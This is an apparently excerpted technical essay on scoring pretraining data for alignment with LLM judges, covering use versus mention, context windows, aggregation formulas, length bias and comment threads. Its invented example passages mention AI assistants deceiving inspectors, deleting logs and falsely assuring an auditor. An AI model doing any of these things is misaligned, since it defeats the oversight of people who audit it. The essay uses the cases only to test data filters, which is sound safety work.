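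If the judge receives only the quoted words, it should give them a 1, because they present deceiving inspectors as clever. If the context unit is the whole paragraph, it should give the same words an 8, because the author uses them as an example of what is wrong.

Cutting at sentence boundaries doesn't solve the problem. The first sentence shows that someone else is speaking, but not whether the author agrees. The last sentence gives the author's verdict but doesn't mention AI, so a judge that sees only that sentence should answer "not applicable". A filter that removes every sentence scoring below 3 would delete the quotation and leave an argument against something no longer in the text.

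Philosophers call this the difference between using words and mentioning them. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models recognise it. Each pair of texts in the test had one containing hate speech or misinformation and a reply challenging it, often by repeating some of its words. GPT-4, the best model in the test, mistook mention for use in 20 per cent of the replies to hate speech and 23 per cent of the replies to misinformation. When asked to detect the harmful content itself, it wrongly flagged 9 and 10 per cent of the replies, respectively.

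The two kinds of error tended to occur together. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8 per cent of the replies in which it had also confused mention with use, but only 4.5 per cent of the others. It made these mistakes even though it saw the whole reply, so a judge may not take a rejection into account even when it is shown one.

Gligorić and colleagues also found that models did better with replies to misinformation that used blunt words such as "fake" or "lying", and worse when the disagreement was subtle. Models were more likely to flag replies that contained quotation marks. On misinformation, GPT-4 flagged 25 per cent of replies with quotation marks and 10 per cent of those without. On hate speech, the rates were 29 and 7 per cent, but this comparison is weak because 29 per cent is what two errors in seven quoted replies would produce. Still, a rejection written in measured academic prose is probably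 harder for a judge to recognise than an angry one, and a lot of writing about AI safety is measured.

Better instructions reduced GPT-4's false flags from 8.9 to 1.6 per cent on hate speech and from 10.2 to 4.2 per cent on misinformation. The researchers defined the distinction in the prompt, stated that mentioning harmful language does not make a text harmful, gave examples and asked the model to reason step by step. With these instructions, GPT-4 also missed slightly more real cases, and its detection of actual hate speech fell from 80 to 78 per cent.

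These figures describe models from 2023 and are a poor guide to the error rates of current judges. Better models won't remove the cause, however, because even a perfect reader can't recognise a rejection that isn't in the text it receives. A rubric that excuses passages for only mentioning a view also lets writers avoid a bad score by attributing their own views to someone else. Gligorić and colleagues warn that speakers can use mentioned language to hide their real intentions. The judge should therefore look for an actual rejection, not just quotation marks or a "he said".

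### Scoring a passage with its surroundings in view

The remedy is to keep the scoring unit small and make the context unit larger. A team can do this in four steps:

1. Divide the document into passages, preferably at paragraph boundaries.
2. Give the judge the rubric, the surrounding material and the passage, with the passage in a separate field or between clear markers.
3. Instruct the judge to score only the marked passage and to use the rest only to work out who is speaking, what the words refer to and whether the author accepts them.
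4. Ask for a supporting quotation, as in the rubric above, and check that it comes from the passage and not from the text around it.

Yeste and Rosso marked their target sentence in a similar way. For DeBERTa, they put markers around it and added whole sentences on both sides until the input was full, so the target was always present and complete. For the large models, they put the target in its own field. A distilled classifier meant to score passages in context needs the same markers in its training data.

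The most useful context depends on where the author's attitude appears. The previous and next passages will usually show that a quotation is there to be refuted, while a comment in a thread may need the comment it replies to. Neighbouring passages help less with a novel or a satire, where the sentence that reveals the author's attitude may be a hundred pages away. A title adds only a few tokens and can reveal the genre, although some titles mislead. A summary can give the author's conclusion if the summarizer understood the text.

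The table gives the cost for a 20,000-token document divided into 50 passages of 400 tokens, again with an 800-token prompt.

| What the judge sees besides the passage | Tokens read |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 |
| A 20-token title | 61,000 |
| A 200-token summary, including the reading needed to write it | about 90,000 |
| The previous and next passages | 99,200 |
| The whole document, with the passage marked | 1,040,000 |

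Showing neighbouring passages requires the model to process about two-thirds more tokens than scoring passages alone. Showing the whole document requires about seventeen times as many, but the team can avoid much of this if the software can store its work on text it has already processed. The team then puts the rubric and the document first in every prompt and repeats the passage to be scored at the end. The model processes the rubric and document (20,800 tokens) once and then 50 passages of 400 tokens, or 40,800 tokens in all. The real saving is smaller than these counts suggest, because the model must still relate each passage to the stored document.

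Numbering the passages and asking for all 50 scores in one call uses even fewer tokens, little more than 20,800. But this brings back the risk that the judge skims over a passage in the middle, and the scores it has just given may also influence the next one.

### When the surroundings leak into the score

The main objection to showing context is that it may do more than help the judge understand the passage. It may also influence the score, even when the judge is told to score only the marked passage. If every paragraph of a mostly admirable article gets a slightly higher score for this reason, the passage scores partly repeat the document score and are less useful for telling passages apart.

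On Page A, the seventh passage scores 1 and both its neighbours score 8. If the neighbours' average contributed 30 per cent of each score, the seventh passage would get 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.1, and a filter that removes passages below 3 would keep it. The sixth passage, which deserves an 8, would fall to about 7 because the seventh is one of its neighbours.

Yeste and Rosso found this kind of leak from notes they added to the prompt. In one article, a minister argues that maintaining living standards requires immigration. Given only this sentence, DeBERTa labelled it "caring". Given the document and two notes on societal security as well, it produced the correct label, "societal security". In the same article, a commissioner admits that the authorities must handle irregular arrivals better. DeBERTa produced the correct label, "following rules", without the notes, but with them it also wrongly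 added "societal security".

They explain that the notes make the model more likely to predict the values the notes describe, and that this affects every sentence in a document because the program selects the notes once per document. The example involves added definitions rather than neighbouring sentences, so it doesn't directly prove that a document's own text biases predictions in the same way. The prompted models' lower scores on full documents are consistent with such a bias, but distraction by irrelevant text would also explain them.

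Because of this risk, passages should be shown with no more context than the judgement requires. A team can score all passages alone first and then rescore only the low ones with their neighbours. If 5 of the 50 passages score low, the second round adds 10,000 tokens to the original 60,000, whereas showing every passage with its neighbours would add 39,200. The other 45 scores can't be affected by a leak. This procedure corrects low scores for quotations that the author rejects, but it misses passages that look good only in isolation, such as the assistant's assurance to the auditor that no logs were missing. The team can estimate how many it misses by also rescoring a random sample of the high-scoring passages in context.

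## Should passage scores be combined by mean, minimum or maximum?

Scoring passages separately produces a list of scores, but a team that keeps, removes or weights whole documents needs one score for each document. How the passage scores are combined can matter more than how accurate the judge is. Page A, from the first section, has one bad passage out of ten. Even if the judge scores every passage correctly, the page gets a 1 by minimum, 7.1 by mean or 8 by maximum.

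### The formulas

Let the passage scores be s₁ to sₙ and the passage lengths in tokens be t₁ to tₙ. The table applies the main rules to Page A, where the passages score 8, 8, 7, 8, 8, 8, 1, 8, 7 and 8, and to Page B, where every passage scores 7.

| Rule | Calculation | Page A | Page B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n | 7.1 | 7 |
| Token-weighted mean | (t₁s₁ + … + tₙsₙ) / (t₁ + … + tₙ) | 7.1 | 7 |
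| Minimum | lowest score | 1 | 7 |
| Maximum | highest score | 8 | 7 |
| Share below 3 | passages scoring below 3, divided by n | 10% | 0% |
| Mean of the worst 2 | average of the two lowest scores | 4 | 7 |
| Power mean, p = −1 | ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p) | 4.6 | 7 |

The plain and token-weighted means agree here only because all the passages are the same length. If the seventh passage of Page A had 1,200 tokens instead of 400, the plain mean would still be 7.1, but it would fall to 6.1 if a program split that passage into three, each scoring 1. The token-weighted mean would be 6.1 in both cases, so it is the safer choice when passages vary in length.

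The share of passages that score above or below a threshold depends on where the threshold is set. With a threshold of 3, scores of 2.9 and 3.1 count differently, while 0 and 2.9 count the same. The share can also be measured in tokens instead of passages. The mean of the k lowest-scoring passages equals the minimum when k is 1 and the mean of all passages when k is the total number of passages.

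The power mean can also give results between the mean and the extremes. It raises each score to the power p, averages the results and takes the pth root. With p = 1 it is the plain mean, and with p = −1 it is the harmonic mean. It approaches the maximum as p rises and the minimum as p falls. Page A gets 7.8 with p = 10, 7.4 with p = 2, and 1.3 with p = −10. One weakness is that when p is negative, a single score of 0 makes the result 0. Adding 1 to every score first and subtracting 1 from the result avoids this, but it also changes Page A's harmonic mean from 4.6 to 5.5.

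*CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which describes a web dataset from the company Meituan, uses two formulas to combine a document's scores on several criteria, rather than the scores of its passages. It uses a harmonic mean for writing quality, so that one severe flaw lowers the result sharply, and a plain sum for the value of the content, so that one great strength can make up for weaknesses elsewhere. Four scores of 5 and the scores 7, 7, 5 and 1 both add up to 20, but their harmonic means are 5 and 2.7.

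The rules also respond differently to length. Take a document with one passage that scores 1 while all the others score 8:

| Rule | 10 passages | 100 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 7.3 | 7.9 |
| Harmonic mean | 4.7 | 7.5 |
| Mean of the worst 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Mean of the worst 20% | 4.5 | 7.7 |
| Minimum | 1 | 1 |

The harmonic mean looks strict on a web page, but it is almost as lenient as the plain mean on a book. Someone who wants one bad passage to count as much in a book as on a web page should use the minimum or a fixed number of the worst passages.

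### Check which way the scale runs

Toxicity classifiers usually give high scores to bad text, while the alignment scale used here gives high scores to good text, so taking the maximum is strict for harm scores but lenient for alignment scores. Subtracting each of page A's alignment scores from 10 gives harm scores of 2, 2, 3, 2, 2, 2, 9, 2, 3 and 2. Their maximum, 9, corresponds to the alignment minimum of 1. The mean is equally strict on both scales, since a mean harm score of 2.9 corresponds to a mean alignment score of 7.1.

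Data Prep Kit's *Hate, Abuse, and Profanity (HAP) Annotation* describes a toxicity tool from IBM that uses the strict rule. The tool splits each document into sentences, scores each sentence with a small classifier from 0 to 1, where 1 means hateful, abusive or profane, and gives the document the highest of these scores. FinePDFs also keeps the higher score, from two excerpts, but on its scale high means good, so copying the maximum rule from one pipeline to the other would reverse its effect.

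### What each rule assumes

Every aggregation rule depends on an assumption about how a document's parts determine its overall label. Machine-learning researchers have studied such assumptions since the 1990s under the name multiple-instance learning, where each training example is a "bag" of several items and only the bag has a label.

*Solving the multiple instance problem with axis-parallel rectangles* (Dietterich, Lathrop and Lozano-Pérez, 1997) covers learning from labelled groups of items, called bags, when the labels of the individual items are unknown. In its drug design example, each bag is a molecule and the items are the shapes it can twist into. A molecule may be active because just one of its shapes fits a binding site, so a bag counts as positive if at least one of its items is positive, and negative otherwise. On a task of predicting which molecules smell of musk, the best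 algorithm tried to work out which shapes were responsible and was right 89 per cent of the time. Algorithms that ignored the bag structure did very poorly.

Document scoring works in the opposite direction, because the judge supplies the passage scores and the team wants the document's score. The same assumption still connects the two levels, namely that one positive item is enough to make the whole positive. Under this rule, the document takes its minimum passage alignment score if "positive" means a bad passage, and its maximum if "positive" means a good one.

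*A review of multi-instance learning assumptions* (Foulds and Frank, 2010) warns that this standard assumption may not hold outside drug design, and that researchers often fail to state which assumption they use instead. *A Vector Symbolic Approach to Multiple Instance Learning* (2025) notes that looser assumptions appeared as researchers applied the method to more varied material, including images and text. Foulds and Frank mention documents split into passages as one example. Several of the alternatives they review have counterparts in alignment scoring.

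A bag's label sometimes depends on a combination of items. A picture shows a beach, for example, only if one part contains sand and another contains water. In a story, the third passage might report neutrally that an assistant deleted its logs, and the eighth might praise the assistant for how it handled the audit. Each could reasonably score 6 if the judge saw it alone, and no formula for combining those scores can then show that the story praises deception. The judge would have to label two separate features of each passage, or read both passages together.

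Other bags count as positive only if they contain a certain number of positive items. *Multiple Instance Learning* (2016), a survey, gives the example of detecting traffic jams in pictures of a road, where each car is a positive item but it takes many cars to make a jam. A rule that removes a document after two flagged passages is based on this kind of assumption.

The plain mean corresponds to what Foulds and Frank call the collective assumption. The probability that a bag is positive is the average of its items' probabilities, with every item weighted equally. This assumption treats the items as a sample from a larger population belonging to that bag. Passages by one writer in a steady mood fit it fairly well, because each is further evidence of the writer's attitude, but a text with one shocking page fits it badly.

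The sampling view matters for teams that score only some passages of each document. If a team scores five random passages of Page A, their mean will on average equal the page's mean. Their minimum will equal the page's minimum only half the time, because half of such samples miss the seventh passage, so a team that wants the minimum has to score every passage.

The term "collective" has more than one meaning in the field. *Multiple Instance Learning for ECG Risk Stratification* (2018) uses it to mean that positive and negative collections differ in their percentage of positive items, which corresponds to the share rule. The 2016 survey uses it for any assumption in which more than one item determines the label.

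Items can also have different weights. Foulds and Frank point out that a plain mean includes irrelevant items, which may bias the result. The travel blog in the first section has one paragraph about a chatbot and thirty about Portugal. If the chatbot paragraph scores 2 and the others are left out, the mean is 2. If the judge gives the others a 5 each, the mean is 4.9, and if it gives them a 10 each, the mean is 9.7.

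Weights can also depend on severity. If every passage below 3 counts five times, Page A's mean falls from 7.1 to 5.4. A related method is a weighted vote, in which each passage counts for or against a label and the side with more total weight wins. Suppose a bad passage has a weight of 10 and a good one a weight of 1. Page A then fails by 10 to 9, but a twenty-passage document with one bad passage passes by 19 to 10.

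The choice of assumption is hard to settle by reasoning alone. Foulds and Frank report that methods that don't strictly follow the standard assumption achieved very competitive results even on the musk data that the assumption was designed for. They also describe a simple approach by Dong, which replaces each bag with summary statistics, such as the averages or the lowest and highest values of its features, and trains an ordinary classifier on these. In some cases it beat every specialised method in the comparison. A team could do the same with passage scores. Reviewers would mark a few hundred whole documents as "keep" or "remove", and a simple model would learn how much weight to give the mean and the minimum. Inconsistent labels would limit how good the learned rule could be, and it might fail on books if the reviewers had seen only web pages.

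### Why long documents look worse

So far we have assumed that the passage scores are correct. But judges make mistakes, and the lowest score in a long document is often wrong.

Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2 per cent of good passages, which is close to GPT-4's best rate on replies to hate speech in the test by Gligorić and colleagues. If the errors are independent, the chance that a document of n good passages gets at least one flag is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

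The last column of the next table shows how noise in the scores affects the minimum. It gives the average minimum score if every passage deserves a 7 and the judge's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

| Passages | At least one false flag | At least two false flags | Average minimum of true 7s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0% | 7.0 |
| 10 | 18% | 1.6% | 5.5 |
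| 50 | 64% | 26% | 4.8 |
| 100 | 87% | 60% | 4.5 |

With this noise, a passage that deserves a 7 scores below 5 about 2.3 per cent of the time. A filter that removes documents with a minimum score below 5 would therefore wrongly remove 21 per cent of these ten-passage documents and 90 per cent of the hundred-passage ones.

Such errors can outnumber correct flags. If 1 per cent of ten-passage documents contain a bad passage and the judge never misses one, about one in 19 flagged documents is bad. For hundred-passage documents with the same 1 per cent rate, the figure is about one in 87.

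The maximum has the opposite bias. If every passage has a true score of 7, the highest of ten measured scores averages 8.5, and the highest of a hundred averages 9.5. A filter that selects documents by their highest-scoring passage therefore favours long ones. Taking the higher of two scores, as FinePDFs does for longer files, adds about 0.6 on average if the noise is the same as in the table and both excerpts are equally good.

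Scoring by sentence produces many more units, about 800 for a 20,000-token document. Even if a classifier wrongly flagged one clean sentence in a thousand, a rule like the one in IBM's tool would flag 55 per cent of clean documents of this length, and 98 per cent of clean 100,000-token books. These figures illustrate the formula, not the tool's performance, because Data Prep Kit doesn't give an error rate per sentence.

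Errors within one document are unlikely to be independent. A judge that misses a writer's irony in one passage will probably miss it in the next. If the errors were perfectly correlated, either all of a document's passages would be wrongly flagged or none would, and the false-flag rate for documents would be 2 per cent at any length. Real rates should fall between 2 per cent and the figures in the table.

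Shared errors make the mean less reliable. If σ is the standard deviation of the error in one passage score and ρ is the correlation between the errors of two passages in the same document, the variance of the plain mean is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

With σ = 1 and independent errors, the standard deviation of the mean is 0.32 for ten passages and 0.10 for a hundred. If the errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.3, it is 0.61 for ten and 0.55 for a hundred, and it can't fall below 0.55 however many passages the judge scores. Splitting a document into more passages does little to make the mean more accurate if the judge has misunderstood the writer throughout.

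Unequal lengths also add noise to a token-weighted mean. In the version of Page A with one 1,200-token passage and nine 400-token passages, the long passage has a quarter of the total weight. If the judge's errors are independent, the weighted mean of these ten scores is only as precise as an unweighted mean of eight.

### Correcting for length

The simplest correction is to lower the threshold as the number of passages grows. To limit false flags to 5 per cent of clean documents with n passages, a team needs a false-flag rate per passage of 1 − 0.95^(1/n), which is 0.51 per cent for ten passages and 0.051 per cent for a hundred. With true scores of 7 and the noise assumed above, the thresholds would be 5.4 for a single passage, 4.4 for ten and 3.7 for a hundred.

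Using a lower threshold for longer documents protects clean books, but it also makes moderately bad passages in books easier to miss. A passage whose true score is 3.5 would fall below the ten-passage threshold about 82 per cent of the time and the hundred-passage threshold about 59 per cent. A passage whose true score is 1 would almost always be caught with either threshold. Whether this tradeoff is acceptable depends on how much the team cares about the milder cases.

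Another correction is to flag a document only if at least two of its passages are flagged. *Training image classifiers using Semi-Weak Label Data* (2021) describes counting positive items and setting a threshold as a natural way to deal with noisy labels. With a 2 per cent false-flag rate and independent errors, requiring two flags reduces the share of clean ten-passage documents that are flagged from 18 to 1.6 per cent. With a hundred passages, 60 per cent of clean documents would still be flagged, and the threshold would have to rise to six flags to reduce that to about 1.5 per cent.

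The drawback of counting flags is that Page A, which has only one bad passage, would pass a two-flag rule unless the judge also flagged a good passage by mistake. The rule suits a team that objects to repeated praise of deception but can tolerate a single lapse. It also doesn't work properly with overlapping windows, because one sentence can produce both flags.

Li and colleagues used a similar idea to remove near-duplicate documents. A program compared the documents' meanings, and each match added penalty points, from 2 for the weakest matches to 8 for the strongest. A document was removed only if its total passed 10, so one match was never enough. The false-positive rate fell from 37.5 to 28.03 per cent among the strongest matches and from 85.0 to 44.37 per cent among the weakest. One likely reason many errors remained is that the same model produced all the similarity scores, so matches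 that were supposed to confirm each other may have shared its mistakes.

The third option is to score the lowest-scoring passage again and act only if the second score is also low. If the second score is independent and has the same 2 per cent error rate, a good passage fails both times only 0.04 per cent of the time. The document-level false-flag rate then drops to 0.4 per cent for ten passages and 4 per cent for a hundred. A clean hundred-passage document has two false flags on average, so rescoring adds only about 2 per cent more calls.

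The weak point is again the assumption that the two readings make independent errors. If the judge repeats half of its false flags on the second reading, 63 per cent of clean hundred-passage documents still fail. Using a different judge, or showing the same judge the neighbouring passages, makes a repeated error less likely than reusing the same judge and prompt. Rescoring also discards some bad passages that the first reading correctly flagged. If each reading detects 90 per cent of bad passages and the readings are independent, both readings flag only 81 per cent.

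Every flagged passage needs this second reading. If only the lowest-scoring one is reread and its 0 proves to be a false alarm, a genuine 2 elsewhere in the document could be missed.

None of these corrections should remove the length effect entirely, because part of it is real. If one passage in a thousand praises deception, about 1 per cent of ten-passage documents and 10 per cent of hundred-passage documents will contain such a passage. Even with a perfect judge, filtering by the minimum score would therefore remove a larger share of books than of web pages. Each hundred-passage book removed would usually mean discarding 99 good passages along with one bad one.

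### A strict filter for text about AI

The closest example to alignment scoring is a keyword filter for text about AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, studied whether the way training text portrays AI systems affects how a model behaves. One of their models needed a training set with very little text about AI, so they wrote a filter to remove it. (A later section covers the training results.)

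The filter uses no judge and doesn't divide documents into passages. It searches the full text of each document for terms on a list, and it can flag a document in two ways:

- Any one of 221 terms is enough by itself. They include fictional machines such as Skynet, AI companies, AI safety organisations and general terms such as "LLM".
- Otherwise, the document must contain one of 128 terms for an intelligent entity, such as "robot", and one of 336 further words, such as "kills", "dangerous" or "extinction".

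The second test has the same logic as the beach example, since neither word is enough alone. But the two words can be anywhere in the document, so the test doesn't show that the robot does the killing. The list of further words includes "goals", so a report on a robot football match would probably be flagged.

Searching the full text makes the test more sensitive to length. Suppose that each 400-token passage has a 2 per cent chance of containing an entity term and, independently, a 5 per cent chance of containing one of the other words, and that passages are independent of each other. A ten-passage document then has a 7 per cent chance of containing both, and a hundred-passage document 86 per cent. If the filter required both in the same passage, the chances would be 1 and 10 per cent. But the filter would then miss any text that introduces a robot on one page and describes its crimes on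 the next.

Tice and colleagues accepted many false flags to miss as little as possible. They labelled 529 documents, of which 230 portrayed AI or other non-human intelligences in conflict with people. They designed the list to catch all 230 while removing less than 10 per cent of the training data. Because they tuned the list to these documents, its success on them is weak evidence that it misses little elsewhere.

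The final list flagged 9.30 per cent of the data for pretraining, the main stage of training, and 7.88 per cent of the data for midtraining, a shorter stage that follows. The first figure appears to be a share of tokens, since 453.5 billion of 500 billion remained. The share of documents would be smaller if the flagged ones were longer than average. The two rates don't show how much document length affected flagging, because the midtraining data had more long documents, which should have raised its rate, but also contained other kinds of text.

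One of the removed documents is part of a podcast transcript, most of which is the host's advertisement for a free networking course. A guest then claims that humans would be in "genocidal conflict" with any other species as intelligent as themselves. The keyword list flagged this document, and GPT-5.1 also picked it out in a separate analysis. The printed remark is about a "human-like species", although Tice and colleagues describe it as being about humans and AIs.

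The score for a transcript like this depends on the aggregation rule. Under the minimum, the guest's remark determines the score. Under a plain mean that includes irrelevant passages, the advertisement would affect the score more than the remark. If the judge marks the advertisement as "not applicable", the score depends only on the remark under both rules.

The strict rule made sense for this experiment, which compared models trained with and without text about AI. Missed documents would have weakened the comparison, while wrongly removed ones could be replaced by resampling the rest of the collection. Tice and colleagues say that their keyword approach is probably unsuitable for production training. A developer who wants to keep good discussions of AI safety has even more reason to avoid it, because it can remove a document just for naming AI safety organisations.

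### Averaging pages to identify a language

Hugging Face tested averaging for language identification when it built FinePDFs. Many of the documents were already divided into pages, so the team could either run the language classifier on each page and average the results, or run it once on the whole document, which took much more memory. Page averaging did slightly better in a comparison on five languages.

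Most PDFs are in one language throughout, which suits the collective assumption. Each page is another reading of the same property, so averaging lets some of the errors cancel out. A mostly French report with one page of English quotations is still a French report, and taking the minimum would misclassify it. In a mixed document, however, alignment can vary from one passage to the next. The result supports averaging for properties that most of a document shares, but it doesn't show that a mean would detect a single page praising deception.

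The classifier had trouble with tables and with pages full of symbols, so Hugging Face removed these before identifying the language. Alignment scoring could similarly leave out passages to which a rubric doesn't apply.

The team also chose each language's cut-off from labelled examples. A large model labelled 20,000 samples per language, and a sample counted as being in a language if any part of it was. The team therefore used these "any part" labels to set a cut-off for an average score. Alignment teams could do something similar, but an average can't be expected to match such a label well when the relevant part is small. For example, one bad passage in ten lowered Page A's mean only to 7.1, still above Page B's 7.

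### Choosing a rule for the task

If one bad passage is unacceptable, the minimum is the right starting point for removing whole documents, provided the team corrects for length and rescores low passages. If the concern is the general tone of a text, the token-weighted mean fits better. As a reasonable compromise, a team might remove documents in which more than 20 per cent of the relevant tokens score below 3. This rule would keep Page A but remove a page with three low-scoring passages. If the training software can drop single passages, the team doesn't need an aggregation rule for removal.

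Giving a document extra weight also repeats any bad passage in it. A token-weighted mean is a natural basis for the weight, which applies to every token, but the mean should be combined with a minimum passage score. For example, a team could give extra weight only to documents with a mean of at least 7 and no passage confirmed to score below 3. Page B would qualify, but Page A would not, despite its higher mean.

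Li and colleagues combine scores in much the same way, again across criteria instead of passages. They remove a document if it falls below the threshold on any one of four criteria (writing, coherence, completeness and safety), which reduced their collection from 34.2 to 23.2 billion documents. They then add up the scores for knowledge, educational value, helpfulness and reasoning, and sample documents with higher sums more often. Their tests support the second step more strongly. Li and colleagues report that models did about as well without the model-based filtering, but visibly worse when uniform sampling replaced weighted sampling. However, the weighted sampling also took diversity into account, so the difference can't all be attributed to the summed scores.

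To measure how common some kind of content is, a team should count passages or tokens across the whole collection and not combine scores within documents first. A count of documents with a low minimum would mix the prevalence of bad text with the length of the documents. Even a count of passages needs correcting for the judge's errors. Suppose 1 per cent of passages are bad, and the judge detects 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. It will flag 2.88 per cent of passages, almost three times the true share. The correction is

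true share = (flagged share − false-flag rate) / (detection rate − false-flag rate),

which gives (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.01. The two error rates have to come from a labelled sample, and a later section explains how to estimate them. Small mistakes in them matter a great deal when the content is rare. If the team believed the false-flag rate was 1 per cent, the formula would give a true share of 2.1 per cent.

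To rewrite a document, an editor needs each passage's score and position, and can then work from the lowest-scoring passage to the highest. Even the minimum score helps only if the software records which passage it came from.

Judge error can also make a rewrite look more effective than it was. If a document has ten passages that all deserve a 7, the lowest score will average 5.5 because of judge error alone. If an editor then changes nothing of substance in the lowest-scoring passage and the judge scores it again independently, the new score will average 7, an apparent improvement of 1.5 points. The team should therefore score each selected passage a second time before anyone rewrites it, and measure the improvement from that second score.

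## How should a comment thread be scored?

The aggregation rules in the previous section suit a document with one writer, but a comment thread has many writers, who often disagree. A passage that praises deception usually reflects the author's own view in an essay, but in a thread it may be one commenter's claim that everyone else is arguing against.

### Five possible units

A thread begins with an opening post. Each later comment replies to that post or to another comment, called its parent, so the thread forms a tree. A branch is one reply together with all the replies below it.

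| Unit | What it shows | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Single comment | what one person wrote | what that person was answering |
| Comment with its parent | whether a reply accepts or rejects the comment before it | anything said earlier |
| Branch | how one exchange developed, including any concessions | objections in other branches |
| Full thread | which claims other people challenged | how much each speaker contributed to the score |
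| Article plus comments | what started the discussion | most of the disagreement, if the article is long |

In the second row, the comment is the scoring unit and its parent belongs only to the context unit, because a single score for both would average the views of two people who may disagree.

A project can use more than one unit of analysis. *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (2026), a study of online advice about abuse carried out through technology, assessed the technical advice in whole Reddit threads but measured toxicity in single comments. It ran Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, on 10,845 English comments, then recorded whether each thread had any flagged comments and how many. The paper notes that a thread can contain both supportive and harmful comments.

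### A hostile post and nine rebuttals

Suppose a 300-token opening post argues that AI assistants should hide their faults from inspectors and insults anyone who objects. The judge gives it a 1. Nine 60-token replies rebut the post, and each scores 8. The table compares this thread with its reverse, in which a good 300-token post scores 8 and nine hostile replies score 1 each.

| Measure | Hostile post, nine rebuttals | Good post, nine hostile replies |
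|---|---|---|
| Mean over comments | 7.3 | 1.7 |
| Token-weighted mean | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| Minimum | 1 | 1 |
| Share of comments below 3 | 10% | 90% |
| Share of tokens below 3 | 36% | 64% |

The mean over comments is the right number for describing how participants in a forum usually talk. For a training weight, the token-weighted mean is better, since more than a third of the tokens come from the hostile post. Teams that can't accept any such text can use the minimum, which gives both threads a 1. The compromise suggested earlier, removing documents with more than 20 per cent of their relevant tokens below 3, would also remove both threads. Deleting only the hostile post would keep 540 tokens of good text, but the post that the rebuttals answer would be missing.

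None of these numbers depends on whether the replies answer the post, so nine general remarks in favour of honesty would produce the same figures. To capture this difference, the judge can also label each reply as accepting its parent, rejecting it, or doing neither. A program can then count the low-scoring comments that nobody rejected. There are none in the first thread and nine in the second, so a filter based on that count would keep the first and remove the second. However, one feeble objection could be enough for the filter to keep a terrible post, so a cautious team might require several.

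The score also depends on how much of the page is included. If the first thread appears below a 4,000-token article that scores 8, the token-weighted mean for the page is 7.6, and the hostile post is only 6 per cent of the text. The article and its comments should usually be scored separately. Scoring only a prefix gives the post more weight. The first 512 tokens of the thread contain the whole post but only about three and a half replies, which lowers the token-weighted mean from 5.5 to 3.9.

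### Votes, position and authorship

Many forums let readers vote on comments, and a team could use the votes as weights. If the hostile post has 90 votes and each reply has 10, the vote-weighted mean is 4.5. Weighting by votes makes sense for measuring what a community approves of, although people also vote for jokes and early comments. It makes less sense for training data, because the model isn't trained on the votes unless the text includes them.

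Votes also depend on position. *Dolma* (2024) describes an open training corpus of three trillion tokens, including text from Reddit. The corpus excludes comments with fewer than 3 votes, partly because low-voted comments are more likely to be deep in a thread. But a rebuttal is always at least one level deeper than the comment it rebuts, so such a filter may remove more objections than claims. Position alone is a poor guide to importance, since the last comment doesn't settle the argument and, on a page sorted by votes, isn't necessarily the most recent.

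Authorship matters most when one person writes many comments. If one user wrote all nine rebuttals, averaging each author's comments first and then averaging across authors gives (1 + 8) / 2 = 4.5 instead of 7.3. The lower figure is better for estimating how many people hold a view, but not for setting a training weight. Names also let the judge check whether a late concession comes from the person who wrote the hostile post.

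### How often the parent changes a human judgement

Scoring comments without context would be safe if seeing the parent comment rarely changed the label. Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Toxicity Detection* with 250 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. One group of crowdworkers saw only the comment, and another also saw its parent and the discussion's title. Each group gave three judgements per comment. The label differed between the groups for 13 comments, or 5.2 per cent. With context, nine of these were labelled toxic and four non-toxic.

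The researchers first tried showing workers more of the earlier comments, but the workers tended to ignore the context completely. The researchers therefore showed only the parent comment and also asked whether it was more or less toxic than the reply. In a further experiment with 20,000 comments, half labelled in context, they found no evidence that context improved toxicity classifiers.

In the follow-up, *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021) had five new raters judge each of 10,000 news-site comments with the parent comment in view. Earlier raters had labelled the same comments without seeing the parent. With the parent in view, the share of raters who called a comment toxic fell for 24.3 per cent of comments, rose for 9.6 per cent and stayed the same for 66.1 per cent. When the researchers reduced these shares to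 yes-or-no labels, 94.7 per cent of the labels were unchanged.

About 5 per cent of labels change in both studies, but the direction differs. Some of the fall in the second study may come from the raters rather than the context, since the original and new raters came from different pools. The groups also differed in size, which by itself can change the share slightly. *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021) likewise reports that context mainly changed labels from toxic to non-toxic.

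The 5 per cent figure is probably far too low for rebuttals. In *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*, Yu, Blanco and Hong (2022) collected 6,846 pairs of Reddit comments, each a reply and its parent, with a word from a list of hate terms in at least one of the two. Separate groups of annotators labelled the replies with and without the parent, as hate, counter-hate (opposing someone else's hate) or neutral. Of the replies labelled counter-hate with the parent visible, only 26.2 per cent got the same label without it, while 55.1 per cent were labelled neutral and 18.7 per cent hate.

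According to the abstract, judgements change for most comments, but the researchers' table and the overall mix of labels imply about 38 per cent. That figure applies to comments chosen for their hateful vocabulary. In random samples, most comments are harmless with or without context, which hides how much judgements of rebuttals depend on it.

If an alignment judge scored each comment on its own and made errors at the same rates, it would correctly identify about two of the nine rebuttals in the example, find nothing relevant in five, and misclassify two as hostile. Marking those five "not applicable" and scoring the two misclassified rebuttals 1 lowers the mean over comments from 7.3 to 3.8 and the token-weighted mean from 5.5 to 2.6.

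### What LLM judges do with replies

LLM judges don't necessarily use context as people do. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared seven language models with crowd raters on the news comments from which Xenos and colleagues drew their sample. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, one of the seven, labelled 1.25 million comments. Among comments that most raters considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12 per cent of those without "you" or a related word and 51 per cent of those with at least four such words. A single human rater flagged 6 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second.

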